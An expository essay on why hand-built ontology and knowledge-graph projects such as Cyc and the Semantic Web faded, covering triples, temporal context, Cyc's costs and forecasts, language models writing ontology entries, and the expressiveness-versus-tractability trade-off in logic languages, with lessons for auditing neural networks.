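# Why ontology and knowledge-graph projects faded, and what interpretability can learn from them

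## What explicit machine knowledge is and how learned knowledge differs

Explicit machine knowledge is information that a computer stores as separate statements in a formal language, so that a person can read each statement and a program can draw conclusions from it. From the 1980s to the 2010s, many researchers expected such statements, largely written by hand, to become the basis of intelligent software. Two of the best-known attempts were Cyc, a project to write down common sense, and the Semantic Web, a plan to publish web data in a form that programs could interpret. Neural networks have since taken over most of the tasks these projects aimed at. A network stores its knowledge in learned numbers, so nobody can simply print that knowledge as a list of statements. Researchers who want to check what a network has learned are therefore trying to recover something like the statements the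 older systems started from, and they may meet some of the same difficulties.

### From a sentence to a triple

A program that handles only strings of characters cannot tell whether "Warsaw" in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" means the Polish capital or a town in Indiana. Google's 2012 launch announcement, *Introducing the Knowledge Graph*, gives the example of "Taj Mahal", which may be a monument or a musician. The remedy is to give each thing its own identifier, which the announcement sums up as "things, not strings". In Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, Eswatini has the identifier Q1050. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) notes that this identifier stayed the same when the country changed its name from Swaziland.

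Once the things have identifiers, the sentence becomes a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object:

(Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a format for triples called RDF. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) gives equally simple examples, such as that Bob is a friend of Alice and that Leonardo da Vinci created the Mona Lisa. The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so triples form a network. A large collection of triples about named things is a knowledge graph. Google's contained more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts at launch. One of the examples in the launch announcement was Curie, with links to her husband and two children.

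People can record a triple without claiming that it is true. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* defines asserting a triple as saying that the relationship holds, and not every triple in a dataset is asserted. A historian, for example, might need to record an old newspaper's claim that Curie was born in Paris without endorsing it. Wikidata similarly gives each statement a rank (normal, preferred or deprecated). According to *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026), ranks let editors keep a statement that no longer holds without presenting it as current.

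An assertion is a statement recorded as true in a knowledge base. It can be a fact about one thing or a general rule. Hogan and colleagues contrast "Santiago is the capital of Chile" with "all capitals are cities"; from the two together, a program can infer that Santiago is a city. The fact fits in a triple, but the rule needs a richer language, such as those used to write ontologies. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain, their relations, and the rules that hold among them. Much of it is convention. One ontology might define an event as having exactly one venue, which would exclude the Olympics, while another might allow several. Hogan and colleagues say that neither definition is the correct one, and that an ontology is useful to the extent that people agree on it and use it consistently.

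Most knowledge graphs have only a light ontology. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) describes them as focused on data about instances, with a shallow set of general rules or almost none. Cyc put more emphasis on general rules. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives as examples that you have to be awake to eat and that you cannot remember events that have not happened yet. Encyclopedias leave these out because their readers already know them.

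### A rule that goes wrong

An inference engine is a program that applies rules to assertions and derives new ones. Suppose that a knowledge base contains two facts and a rule:

1. (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)
2. (Warsaw, country, Poland)
3. If (x, born in, c) and (c, country, k), then (x, born in, k).

The engine looks for values that fit the rule's conditions. It finds x = Marie Curie, c = Warsaw and k = Poland, and derives (Marie Curie, born in, Poland). The inference is valid, and most people would accept both facts it starts from. But Curie was born on 7 November 1867, and the Nobel Prize website's question-and-answer page *Marie Curie* explains that Warsaw then belonged to the Russian Empire. The site's fact page, also titled *Marie Curie*, gives her birthplace as "Warsaw, Russian Empire (now Poland)" and, a few lines further down, as "Warsaw, Poland". Human readers reconcile the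 two without noticing, but an inference engine passes whichever one it has to the next rule, perhaps one about citizenship.

The problem is the second fact, which is true today but was false in 1867. Hogan and colleagues suggest that arguably all facts hold only relative to some context, such as a time, a place or a source. One of their examples, similar to Curie's, is that Arica has been a Chilean city since 1883, according to the Treaty of Ancón. Facts can also omit context other than dates. To illustrate deduction, *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2024) takes the facts that Alice works at XYZ Corp and that XYZ Corp is located in New York, and concludes that Alice works in New York. That conclusion is false if she works at the company's Boston branch.

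A repair exists. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, attach a period of validity to each fact and make the rule compare the periods. Applied to Curie, their scheme looks like this:

If (x, born in, c)[T₁] and (c, country, k)[T₂], and T₁ overlaps T₂, then (x, born in, k)[the overlap of T₁ and T₂].

Here T₁ is 7 November 1867. If the triple that puts Warsaw in Poland has a period that starts in 1918, the two periods do not overlap, and the engine derives nothing from that triple. If another triple puts Warsaw in the Russian Empire for a period that includes 1867, the periods do overlap, and the engine derives that Curie was born in the Russian Empire.

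The repaired rule works only if somebody has entered the dates. Falquet and Aljalbout note that a missing start or end typically stands for minus or plus infinity. An undated (Warsaw, country, Poland) then overlaps with everything, and the repaired rule makes the same mistake as the original. A blank can also mean either that a fact cannot change, like the location of the 1969 Woodstock festival, or only that it holds at present, like the thickness of a glacier. In January 2025, about 20% of Wikidata's 1.6 billion statements had any qualifier (an extra detail attached to a statement), and fewer than a tenth of those qualifiers limited the context in which the statement holds. Many statements need no such limit, so these figures don't measure how many dates are missing.

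Falquet and Aljalbout also found 16,191 items on which editors had attached a country directly to a place of birth. They consider this generally a misuse, since the country should follow from the city's entry. That seems right if the city's entry gives dates for the countries it has belonged to. Otherwise, the country attached to the birthplace may be the only record that Curie, for example, was born under Russian rule.

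Cyc dealt with the problem by sorting its assertions into contexts. Lenat calls a context a microtheory when it covers the common cases of one topic. The assertion "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" holds in ordinary daylight but fails during heart surgery. Moving an assertion to another context requires adding any assumptions that the two contexts do not share. The fact that Warsaw belonged to the Russian Empire would go into a context for nineteenth-century Europe. RDF handles dates with extra triples. W3C's primer, for example, uses four to record that Bob has been interested in the Mona Lisa since 4 October 1998.

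Even then, somebody has to decide what the words mean. Warsaw was in a part of the Russian Empire called Congress Poland, so whether Curie was born "in Poland" depends partly on whether the ontology counts a nominal kingdom under the tsar as a country. People have to make all of these repairs, and the limit their labour sets on the size and quality of a knowledge base is called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

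### What a neural network has instead

A neural network contains no list of statements. It is a long calculation. A language model splits a text into pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. A simple layer computes

$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

where x is the incoming list, W and b are learned numbers, and f is a fixed function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. The learned numbers are the weights. They stay the same from one text to the next. The results, h, are the activations, and the network computes them afresh for every text. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, an algorithm compares the prediction with the piece that actually follows, and it then adjusts the weights slightly so that the right piece becomes more probable.

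After enough of this, a model given the words "Marie Curie was born in" assigns a high probability to "Warsaw", although nobody entered that fact. No single weight is labelled with Curie's name, and the weights that help produce "Warsaw" here also help complete sentences about Chopin. The model also has no separate rule about cities and countries that an engineer could open and correct. If it answers "Poland" to one question about her birth and "the Russian Empire" to another, an engineer cannot fix the inconsistency by adding a date to line 2.

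Researchers who want to interpret a network look for features, which are neurons, directions or other units in the activations that they treat as representing one concept. Take a toy network with three activations, a = (0.2, 1.1, −0.4), and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The strength of the feature is the dot product, 0.2 × 0.6 + 1.1 × 0.8 + (−0.4) × 0 = 1.0. If that number is high on texts about Poland and low on other texts, a researcher might label the direction "Poland". The label is a hypothesis about what existing numbers represent, whereas people building an ontology choose a concept and its name before they add facts about it.

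A feature also represents much less than a triple. The "Poland" direction could be strong on "Curie was born in Poland", on "Curie was not born in Poland" and on a recipe for pierogi. It corresponds at best to one of a triple's three places. It doesn't specify a relation or distinguish asserting a statement from mentioning it, so finding the feature does not settle what the model believes. A model belief, in a sense strict enough to check, is a proposition that the model treats as true consistently across wordings, contexts and consequences. A model that names Warsaw when asked for Curie's birthplace, but Paris when asked about her birth certificate, has no such belief about where she was born.

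GPTKB is a knowledge base made by materialization, which means systematically asking a language model for its facts and storing the answers as triples. Its entry for *Maria Salomea Skłodowska* (Curie's name at birth) gives her birthplace as Warsaw, Congress Poland, Russian Empire, while its entry for *Maria Curie-Skłodowska* gives Warsaw, Poland. One entry spells the relation "birthPlace" and the other "birth_place", which suggests that they come from different releases, so the disagreement may not exist within any one model. Still, the entries again show the problems of naming a country without a date and of telling when two names belong to one person.

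### What faded and what did not

Expert systems came first. These programs of the 1970s and 1980s, such as Stanford's MYCIN for choosing antibiotics, ran on rules taken from specialists. Cyc started in 1984, and its founder, Lenat, described it as an expert system for all everyday objects and actions. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila described a Semantic Web in which software agents would gather data from many sites, reason over it and do tasks such as scheduling appointments (recounted in Scherp, Groener and colleagues, 2024, *Semantic Web*). Later that decade, attention moved to linked data, the more modest practice of publishing triples that refer to one another's identifiers. Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012, and the Wikimedia Foundation launched Wikidata the same year. ChatGPT brought large language models to the general public in late 2022.

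The ambition to make hand-built, explicit knowledge the source of machine intelligence faded over this period. Lenat had turned it into a testable prediction that people would write about a million axioms, and that from the mid-1990s language understanding and machine learning would build on this critical mass to collect the rest. On this view, hand-written knowledge had to come first because a system learns only at the fringe of what it already knows. Language models instead got their abilities by learning from huge amounts of text, without a base of axioms. Scherp and colleagues remark that chatbots with web access resemble the agents of the 2001 vision. If so, such agents now exist, but their intelligence did not come from hand-built ontologies.

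Explicit knowledge bases are still in use, though they do a narrower job than their early advocates had in mind. By August 2025 Wikidata had more than 120 million items and had received over 2 billion edits, and Cortés and colleagues put the current rate at 300 to 1,100 edits a minute. Hogan and colleagues list Amazon, Bloomberg, LinkedIn and many other companies that use knowledge graphs for tasks such as search, recommendations and risk assessment.

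### What an audit might be after

An audit is a check by outsiders. Wanting to see what a system knows can mean at least three different things.

One is to read what the system represents as true. With a knowledge base, an auditor can look up Curie and find the triple, but reading the stored statements is not enough, because the rules imply others that nobody wrote down. In the example, "born in Poland" appears only after the engine runs. With a network, the auditor has to query the model or interpret its features.

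Another aim is to trace each statement to its source, or provenance. Wikidata's editors are supposed to give at least one reference for each statement. RDF lets publishers group triples under a name that identifies their source, although W3C warns that RDF has no standard way to tell other users that the name is being used for this purpose. A network's weights come with no references. A model can produce a citation for Curie's birthplace, but the citation is also generated and may have nothing to do with the texts that shaped the answer.

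The remaining aim is to know that the statement drives the system's behaviour. If a program answers only through its inference engine, this is easy to test by deleting the statement. Without (Warsaw, country, Poland), the program no longer draws its conclusion about Curie unless something else supports it. In a product that combines a knowledge graph with a language model, the triple can be correct, well sourced and shown to the user while the answer comes from the model's weights. Researchers can run the corresponding test on a network by intervening on a feature or a weight and checking whether the behaviour changes as they predicted.

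Asking a system what it did is a poor substitute for checking its logs. Scherp and colleagues report that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write and run queries against a knowledge graph and use the results in its replies. As evidence, they cite a series of prompts from January 2024 that asked the chatbot whether it had access to DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, and how it got that access, and that requested an example. The chatbot may well have run the queries, but an auditor would want to confirm that in the query log.

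## Entering knowledge by hand: Cyc and the cost of common sense

People have to fill a knowledge base before anyone can read or audit it. For expert systems, this meant interviewing specialists, who often struggled to put their working rules into words, and then fitting their answers into an engineer's categories. This was the original knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In the 1985 plan for Cyc, Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd paired it with a second problem, brittleness, meaning that programs broke down on cases their builders had not foreseen. Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had reported reddish spots. A doctor whose specialised knowledge doesn't fit a case can fall back on general knowledge, such as that cars don't catch diseases, but the program had no such knowledge.

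### Two programs that ran out of discoveries

Lenat came to believe that people would have to type in this general knowledge largely because of his experience with two programs he had written. The first was AM (the Automated Mathematician), his 1976 doctoral project. According to Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding interesting mathematics. It kept a list of scored tasks and always did the one with the highest score. If it found very few examples of a concept, for instance, one heuristic added the task of generalizing that concept. Generalizing the concept of two identical lists in this way can lead to the concept of two lists with the same length, which is close to the idea of a number. AM reportedly got as far as prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, though Lenat was the one who recognized and named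 them.

Then AM drifted into trivial arithmetic and stopped, with a warning that no remaining task scored above 200. Lenat's explanation was roughly that each good discovery draws on about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic contributes to about 24 discoveries. N heuristics therefore make about 24N contributions, enough for about N discoveries. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* attributes AM's limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

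The next program, EURISKO, could also write heuristics. AM's concepts were short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often gave another sensible mathematical function. The same changes to a heuristic almost always gave nonsense, so Lenat designed a new language for EURISKO. In 1981 he used EURISKO to win a war-game tournament with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, against opponents who typically had about 20 large ones. He credited himself with 60% of the win and the program with 40%. Every morning he went through the night's results, deleting bad heuristics and adding good ones. One heuristic had reached nearly the top score by listing itself as a discoverer of every promising conjecture. Like AM, EURISKO eventually made fewer and fewer discoveries, because its rules for inventing heuristics were also limited in number.

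Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from a huge stock of everyday knowledge. That's plausible, but nobody tested it by giving AM or EURISKO a large stock of common sense to see whether the discoveries would continue. Critics complained in 1984 that Lenat had described AM too vaguely for others to rebuild it, and he never released the code, so outsiders couldn't work out which parts had produced its results. Haase remarked in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

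### Priming the pump

Lenat called his remedy a knowledge pump. People would prime it by entering common sense by hand until the system could learn by reading and by talking with people, needing less and less help. When it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would run experiments to learn more.

The 1985 plan mostly covered the stage of entering knowledge by hand. A small team would encode about 400 articles, one of each kind, from a one-volume desk encyclopedia. Another 10 to 50 people would then add the remaining 30,000 or so by copying the most similar entry and editing it. For example, the entry for Britannia metal would start as a copy of the one for pewter. Lenat and his colleagues expected this to take about 150 person-years, at a rate of one paragraph per person per day.

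For each of the first 400 articles, the team encoded what the text stated, moved each fact up to the most general concept it was true of, and wrote down what the author had assumed that readers knew. Even the first step could be hard. One article mentioned that grebes, a kind of diving bird, have small wings. Are they small next to a metre stick, small for a water bird, or small for the size of a grebe? The team found six readings and created a separate relation for each. (The author meant that grebes have smaller wings for their bodies than other water birds do.)

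Unstated knowledge took longer. In one test case, one sentence reported that Napoleon had died on St. Helena and another that Wellington was saddened. To connect them, the team needed assertions that Wellington was still alive, that news of famous people spreads, and that enemies take an interest in each other. They ended up writing a hierarchy of human goals to explain why anyone would pass the news on.

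Lenat and his colleagues were unusually explicit about what would count as failure. In autumn 1985, an average encyclopedia article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. They guessed that this would fall to one new concept per ten articles after the first few thousand, and warned that otherwise the knowledge base might keep "exploding in size". If they couldn't encode one article of each kind within a few years, they would rethink the whole project. But by 1990 they had changed the target from the encyclopedia's contents to the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out. This was probably the right decision, given what they wanted Cyc to do, but it makes it hard to tell whether they met the original milestones.

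### Forecasts and outcomes

The forecasts for 1985 and 1995 in the table come from Lenat's papers, and the 2016 claim comes from MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Liu collected the others, and most of the outcomes, from reports, talks and news articles.

| Year | Size of Cyc | Forecast or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Just begun | A desk encyclopedia encoded by about 1993 | The team changed its target |
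| 1990 | About 1 million assertions, 50,000 concepts | Pump primed by 1995 | A major rewrite undid some of the work |
| 1995 | About 1 million axioms, 100,000 concepts, after a person-century | High hopes for reading and machine learning within ten years | In 2006, about half of machine-translated sentences were correct |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | 100 million by 2007, with help from the public | About 30 million by 2022 |
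| 2016 | More than 15 million assertions | Cyc essentially done, apart from specialist knowledge | In 2023, people still checked every axiom by hand |

Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc needed also kept changing. In 1991 a news article put the break-even point at about 10 million facts. Lenat wrote of a million axioms in 1995. In 2001 he expected Cyc to match a typical person at 100 million assertions, and in 2015 he said the initial knowledge entry was 95% complete at 15 million. Because the threshold was so uncertain, a missed deadline could always mean that Cyc needed more assertions rather than that the theory was wrong.

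### What an assertion cost

Liu's tally for the whole project is about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is

$$\frac{\$200{,}000{,}000}{30{,}000{,}000} \approx \$6.70$$

per assertion or, at 2,000 working hours a year, about eight minutes of somebody's time. Paulheim (2019) gives $120 million and 21 million axioms and rules as of June 2017, which comes to about $5.70 each. Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, estimates that a manually curated triple costs $2 to $6 and an automatically extracted one 1 to 15 cents. So Cyc was close to the top of the range for manual work or slightly above it, and at least 38 times as expensive as extraction.

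It's less clear whether entering assertions got cheaper. Cyc had 1.5 million assertions in 2001 and had cost $60 million by 2002, or about $40 per assertion, but that money also paid for the software and the false starts. Liu estimates that each assertion added after 2015 cost only $0.70, and suggests that a company's written business rules are easier to formalize than intuitions about fruit and vegetables. Yet subtracting Paulheim's 2017 totals from Liu's leaves $80 million for 9 million assertions, or nearly $9 each. These totals are rounded and come from scattered public statements, so I wouldn't infer a trend in either direction.

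An assertion is also an awkward unit of measurement. Lenat called the exact number a red herring because a general rule can replace many specific assertions. For about a thousand occupations, the team wrote one rule that occupations are more or less separate, plus a thousand assertions such as "Surgeons are doctors". This saved them from writing about a million others (1,000 × 999 pairs) such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". Writing those out would have given Cyc a more impressive total and a lower cost per assertion. Assertions also differ in value, and a rule about what people can see in daylight may be worth many triples extracted from Wikipedia.

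Paulheim also quotes an early estimate that 350 person-years and 250,000 rules would be enough. By 2017 the project had used about three times as much labour and produced 84 times as many axioms and rules. By this measure, people wrote assertions much faster than expected, but they never reached the point at which the system would take over the writing.

### Learning to read

To take over the work of entering knowledge, Cyc had to read English, which takes common sense. Lenat pointed out that a reader needs to know the sizes of things to tell which kind of pen can hold a box and which kind fits inside one. He called this a chicken-and-egg relationship, since Cyc was supposed to get common sense from reading.

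The circle isn't necessarily vicious. A program with a little common sense could read easy sentences, people could correct its mistakes, and the corrected assertions could help it with harder sentences. Whether this saves labour depends on how long the corrections take. Suppose that writing an assertion by hand takes h minutes and checking a proposed one takes c minutes, and that a share p of the proposals are right. If people rewrite the wrong ones from scratch, the average usable assertion takes c + (1 − p)h minutes. That is less than h only if

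$$c < p\,h$$

With h at eight minutes and half of the proposals right, checking has to take less than four minutes to be worthwhile.

Little has been published on how well Cyc could read. In 1994 its developers reported that its grammar module could handle about 75% of the sentences in news stories from a typical issue of *USA Today*, and that Cyc could interpret most of those if it had all the proper names. In 2006 they reported a system that translated text into CycL, Cyc's formal language. Human reviewers judged about half of its translations correct. Liu searched the literature and found only four example sentences, all of them simple, such as "Bill Clinton sleeps." Checking was also slow, because a person had to decide whether each new axiom was true by default, how general it was and which microtheory it belonged in. Choosing the microtheory alone could take a trained ontologist several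 minutes. Given that error rate and checking time, machine reading would have saved little labour, if any.

Cyc did better in narrow domains. From 2004 to 2008, Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the project, ran a terrorism database in which a lightly trained analyst could enter up to 100 assertions an hour. The software turned typed English into a partly completed form, and the analyst fixed it. But an analyst who fills in forms about known groups and attacks has already settled most of the questions that made grebes difficult.

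In a 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, Lenat treated language understanding as unfinished and hoped that neural networks could translate English into CycL. They judged that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding language. Liu finds this close to a contradiction, since Lenat had argued for decades that translation requires common sense and that networks trained from scratch can't have any. Lenat could reply that a translator may be useful without understanding much, as long as something else checks its output. That seems right, but he would have to give up his main argument for writing axioms by hand, which was that the axioms had to come first.

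### What Cyc was used for

Cyc did find users, and its best-documented application is at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors used it from about 2007 to find patients for research. A doctor typed a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation). Cyc listed possible interpretations, the doctor chose among them, and the system queried a patient database and showed the reasoning behind each match. According to a 2019 talk by Lenat, the project needed about 120,000 new assertions, but 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already in its knowledge base. If so, this is the strongest evidence that a broad base of common sense helps in a specialist field. The evidence would be more convincing if someone had compared Cyc with a system built only for cardiology.

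MIT Technology Review describes a more everyday inference, from Cyc's work for financial firms. Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organizational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier. People who sit together usually know each other, but nobody thinks to put that in a company database.

Cycorp also stayed in business for decades, and US government agencies provided about half of its revenue for much of that time. Liu argues that its known commercial work consisted of ordinary expert systems and data integration, and former employees gave mixed accounts of how much common sense contributed. Customers can be satisfied with a system's answers without knowing which assertions were needed to produce them.

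Outsiders couldn't settle the question because Cycorp published little. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic methods, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Several organizations had evaluated it, but the results stayed private. Cycorp released parts of the knowledge base as OpenCyc, then took most of its public documentation offline between 2014 and 2016. Lenat often cited the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, as a mark of real understanding. Yet Liu found no Cyc results on any public benchmark. Although each assertion in Cyc was readable in principle, few people outside the company had access to most of them.

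### Language models as authors

Researchers now use language models to write entries for knowledge bases. In an early example, *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2022), West and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to write triples about everyday events, such as what a person is likely to want after something happens. They then trained a second model on human judgements to filter out the bad triples. The resulting collection was larger, more accurate and more diverse than a comparable one written by people. People still had to judge examples, but only enough to train the filter.

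In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) set the model a harder task, because each new entry has to fit a detailed ontology. Their ontology has about 9,000 concepts, with an average of 16 properties each, and a lexicon links about 30,000 English word senses to them. They gave Claude 4.5 these resources, 1,780 validated examples of sentence meanings, and short instructions for replacing a fuse on a ship. Their language analyser flagged six unknown words, two missing senses of known words, and the compound "power panel".

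In one example, the word "holder" came from an instruction to insert the fuse into the holder. The ontology requires the destination of an insertion to be a physical object or a place. The model looked for similar words in the lexicon, found that "receptacle" was linked to the concept CONTAINER, and proposed that a holder is a container used for holding. "Power panel" fitted no existing concept, so the model proposed a new one, a device that distributes electricity and has circuit breakers and a door as parts. These steps are Nirenburg and colleagues' reconstruction; they don't claim that the model computed its answer this way. In all, the model produced nine lexicon entries and two new concepts, all of which passed automatic checks for problems such as circular definitions and parts of the wrong type.

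This is much closer to what Lenat wanted in 1985 than Cyc's reading ever got. The model builds on a large existing base, much as Lenat's knowledge enterers were supposed to copy and edit existing entries, and the ontology catches some of the model's mistakes. However, the ontology took three decades to build, and Nirenburg and colleagues haven't yet measured accuracy at scale or how much labour the method saves.

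An entry can also pass the checks and be false. The model linked "fuse" to the concept CIRCUIT-BREAKER with an added constraint, then left out that constraint when it listed circuit breakers among the parts of a power panel. The instructions were about replacing a fuse, whereas an electrician resets a tripped circuit breaker. The entry passed because a part of a device has to be a physical object, and a circuit breaker is one. Someone who knows about fuses would have to catch the error.

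Nirenburg and colleagues hope that people will eventually validate entries instead of writing them. In terms of the inequality above, a good enough model brings p close to 1, and the human time per assertion falls to about c, the time it takes to check one. A better model can't reduce that time further unless checking gets faster or people check less. At one minute each, checking 30 million assertions would take 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years. That is an eighth of the labour that went into Cyc, but more than the 1985 plan allowed for entering the bulk of the encyclopedia.

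People could instead check a random sample to estimate how many assertions are wrong, but they wouldn't learn which ones. If 98% of 30 million assertions are right, 600,000 are wrong. At that rate, if errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on five assertions has about a 10% chance of using at least one wrong one.

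## Drawing conclusions: expressive languages against fast reasoning

Most of the answers that people want from a knowledge base have to be inferred from its assertions. For example, nobody entered the number of thumbs that Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, but Cyc can infer it from a general rule about people. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, estimate that Cyc's tens of millions of assertions imply tens of billions of new ones after a single step of reasoning, and trillions of trillions after a few more. No computer can store all of these, so an inference engine has to search for those relevant to a question. Wolfram (2023) recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat at first thought of this search as the main problem.

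### Working backwards from a question

One common method, backward chaining, starts from the question and looks for rules that could answer it. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, give a tiny program that amounts to this:

1. Mary is a parent of Bill.
2. Sam is a parent of Bill.
3. Mary is female.
4. If y is a parent of x, and y is female, then y is the mother of x.

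Suppose someone asks who Bill's mother is. No fact gives the answer, but the conclusion of rule 4 matches the question if x is Bill, so the engine replaces the question with two smaller ones: who is a parent of Bill, and is that person female? Mary is a parent of Bill by fact 1 and female by fact 3, so she is the answer. If the engine had tried Sam first, it would have found no fact or rule showing that Sam is female and gone back to try Mary.

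Changing the order of the conditions leaves the logic the same but can greatly affect how long the search takes. An engine that starts with "y is female" may have to go through every woman in the knowledge base to find Bill's mother. Somebody has to know which order is better, and ordinary logic provides no way to record that knowledge.

The search also grows with the number of rules. If three rules match every question, and each replaces it with one new question, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches after ten steps. With a fourth such rule, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, about 18 times as many. Adding true and useful rules can therefore make a system too slow to answer questions it could answer before.

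### What a language lets people leave unsaid

Levesque and Brachman argued that the more a language can express, the harder it is to compute what follows from statements in it. They mostly used "more expressive" to mean that a language lets people leave more unsaid. In first-order logic, which has "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", someone can state that either Bill or George is a parent of Sue without saying which. A map, by contrast, can't show that a river runs through one of two distant towns without showing which one.

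An ordinary database resembles the map. If it lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373, a program can answer "How many are there?" by counting. Suppose someone adds that csc148 or csc149 is also a computer science course, or both are, and that csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number. There must then be three courses, but the program has to work that out by ruling out csc149, whose number is odd. Each extra "either … or" can double the number of cases to consider. In their teaching slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out that 30 of them give about a billion cases.

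An "or" can make reasoning slow even when it is only implicit in the language. Levesque and Brachman compared two small languages for describing kinds of things. The smaller one lets people describe a person whose friends are all doctors. The larger one adds an operator that narrows a relation, so people can also describe a person whose *male* friends are all doctors. The task is to decide whether one description covers everything that fits another. In the smaller language, this takes time at most proportional to n², where n is the length of the descriptions. In the larger one, it is at least as hard as a family of logic problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most experts believe no fast method exists.

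Neither language has an "or" operator, but the extra operator introduces "or" indirectly. Everybody either has a male friend or has none, and if someone has none, "all of this person's male friends are doctors" is trivially true. A program may have to consider both cases and, within each, both cases for the next such relation. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, had already described the difficulty of this reasoning as "perilously sensitive" to small changes in the language.

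### From polynomial time to no complete procedure

The same trade-off applies to ontology languages. The first two rows of this table cover versions of OWL, W3C's standard ontology language for the web.

| Language | Something it can express | Cost of finding what follows, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 EL and OWL 2 QL | Every speaker gives some talk | Polynomial, such as n² or n³ |
| OWL 2 DL | A person who attends at most 20 talks, at least 3 of them on logic | At least doubly exponential, 2 to the power 2ⁿ |
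| First-order logic | Anyone who lives and works at the same address is a homeworker | A search may never end |
| Higher-order logic | Any property that 0 has, and that each number passes on to the next, belongs to every number | No procedure finds everything that follows |

In polynomial time, doubling the size of the problem multiplies the work by a fixed factor, such as four for n². OWL 2 has three restricted versions, called profiles, whose main tasks can be done in polynomial time. OWL 2 EL, which biomedical ontologies use, achieves this by leaving out "or" and most uses of "not". OWL 2 QL is for querying large amounts of data, and its guarantee covers growth in the data when the ontology and query stay fixed. OWL 2 RL suits rule engines like the one that found Bill's mother.

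Full OWL 2 DL is decidable, so a program can always reach a correct yes or no, though it may take a very long time. OWL 2 DL is in the complexity class N2EXPTIME, in which even a program that guessed correctly at every choice could need a doubly exponential number of steps. For n = 10, n² is 100 and 2ⁿ is 1,024, but the doubly exponential 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

First-order logic is undecidable. A program can generate every possible proof, so it will eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from the knowledge base. If a statement doesn't follow, the program may run forever, and a user can't tell by waiting whether a proof is about to appear.

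Higher-order logic can also make general claims about properties, as in the last row of the table. On the standard reading of the logic, such claims are enough to describe the whole numbers exactly. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no procedure can generate all the truths about whole numbers, so no proof procedure for higher-order logic can be complete.

### Smaller languages or missing answers

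Worst cases may be rare, and Levesque and Brachman knew that theorem provers often do well in practice. A mathematician with an open problem can let a prover run for months. But Levesque and Brachman had in mind a robot that has to find out whether it is raining before it can act. It needs a quick answer, and nobody could describe an "average" question well enough to guarantee one. The prover could be stopped after a fixed time and return "unknown", but they called this a pseudo-solution because the system's conclusions would then depend on the speed of a particular program as well as on the knowledge base. They preferred languages small enough for complete reasoning to be fast.

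Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, replied that such languages are too weak to be general-purpose. They had worked with NIKL, one of the restricted systems, and found that users got around its limits by writing their own code, which brought back slow reasoning in a different form for each application. Users also have to enter any concept the language can't define as a name without a definition. In a language without "or", for instance, they can't define a parent as a mother or a father, so the program can't infer that mothers are parents unless someone adds that fact separately. Doyle and Patil wanted expressive languages and would accept incomplete answers as long as the system spent its time where answers were most valuable.

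Later work on description logics, the family of languages behind OWL, supports part of each position. Baader reports in *Description Logics* that the early systems used fast algorithms that missed some of the relationships their definitions implied. In the 1990s, researchers developed complete algorithms for much more expressive languages. These take exponential time or worse in the hardest cases, but optimized versions perform quite well on large knowledge bases from real applications. Doyle and Patil were right that the worst case is a poor guide to usefulness. But researchers in this field largely abandoned incomplete algorithms, because a program that returns "no" for something its definitions imply is not following the meaning of the language.

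### Cyc's thousand shortcuts

Cyc's developers made the opposite choice. They began with a simple language of objects and attributes, but it was awkward for expressing relations among three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", or one country's beliefs about what another wants. So they moved to first-order logic with higher-order extensions. By 1995, Lenat wrote, they had given up completeness "in return for expressiveness and efficiency".

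Cyc's developers made reasoning efficient by storing knowledge at two levels. The epistemological level holds every assertion in CycL, a form people can read and edit. The heuristic level holds additional copies in formats that make particular kinds of reasoning fast, along with a special-purpose reasoner for each kind. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

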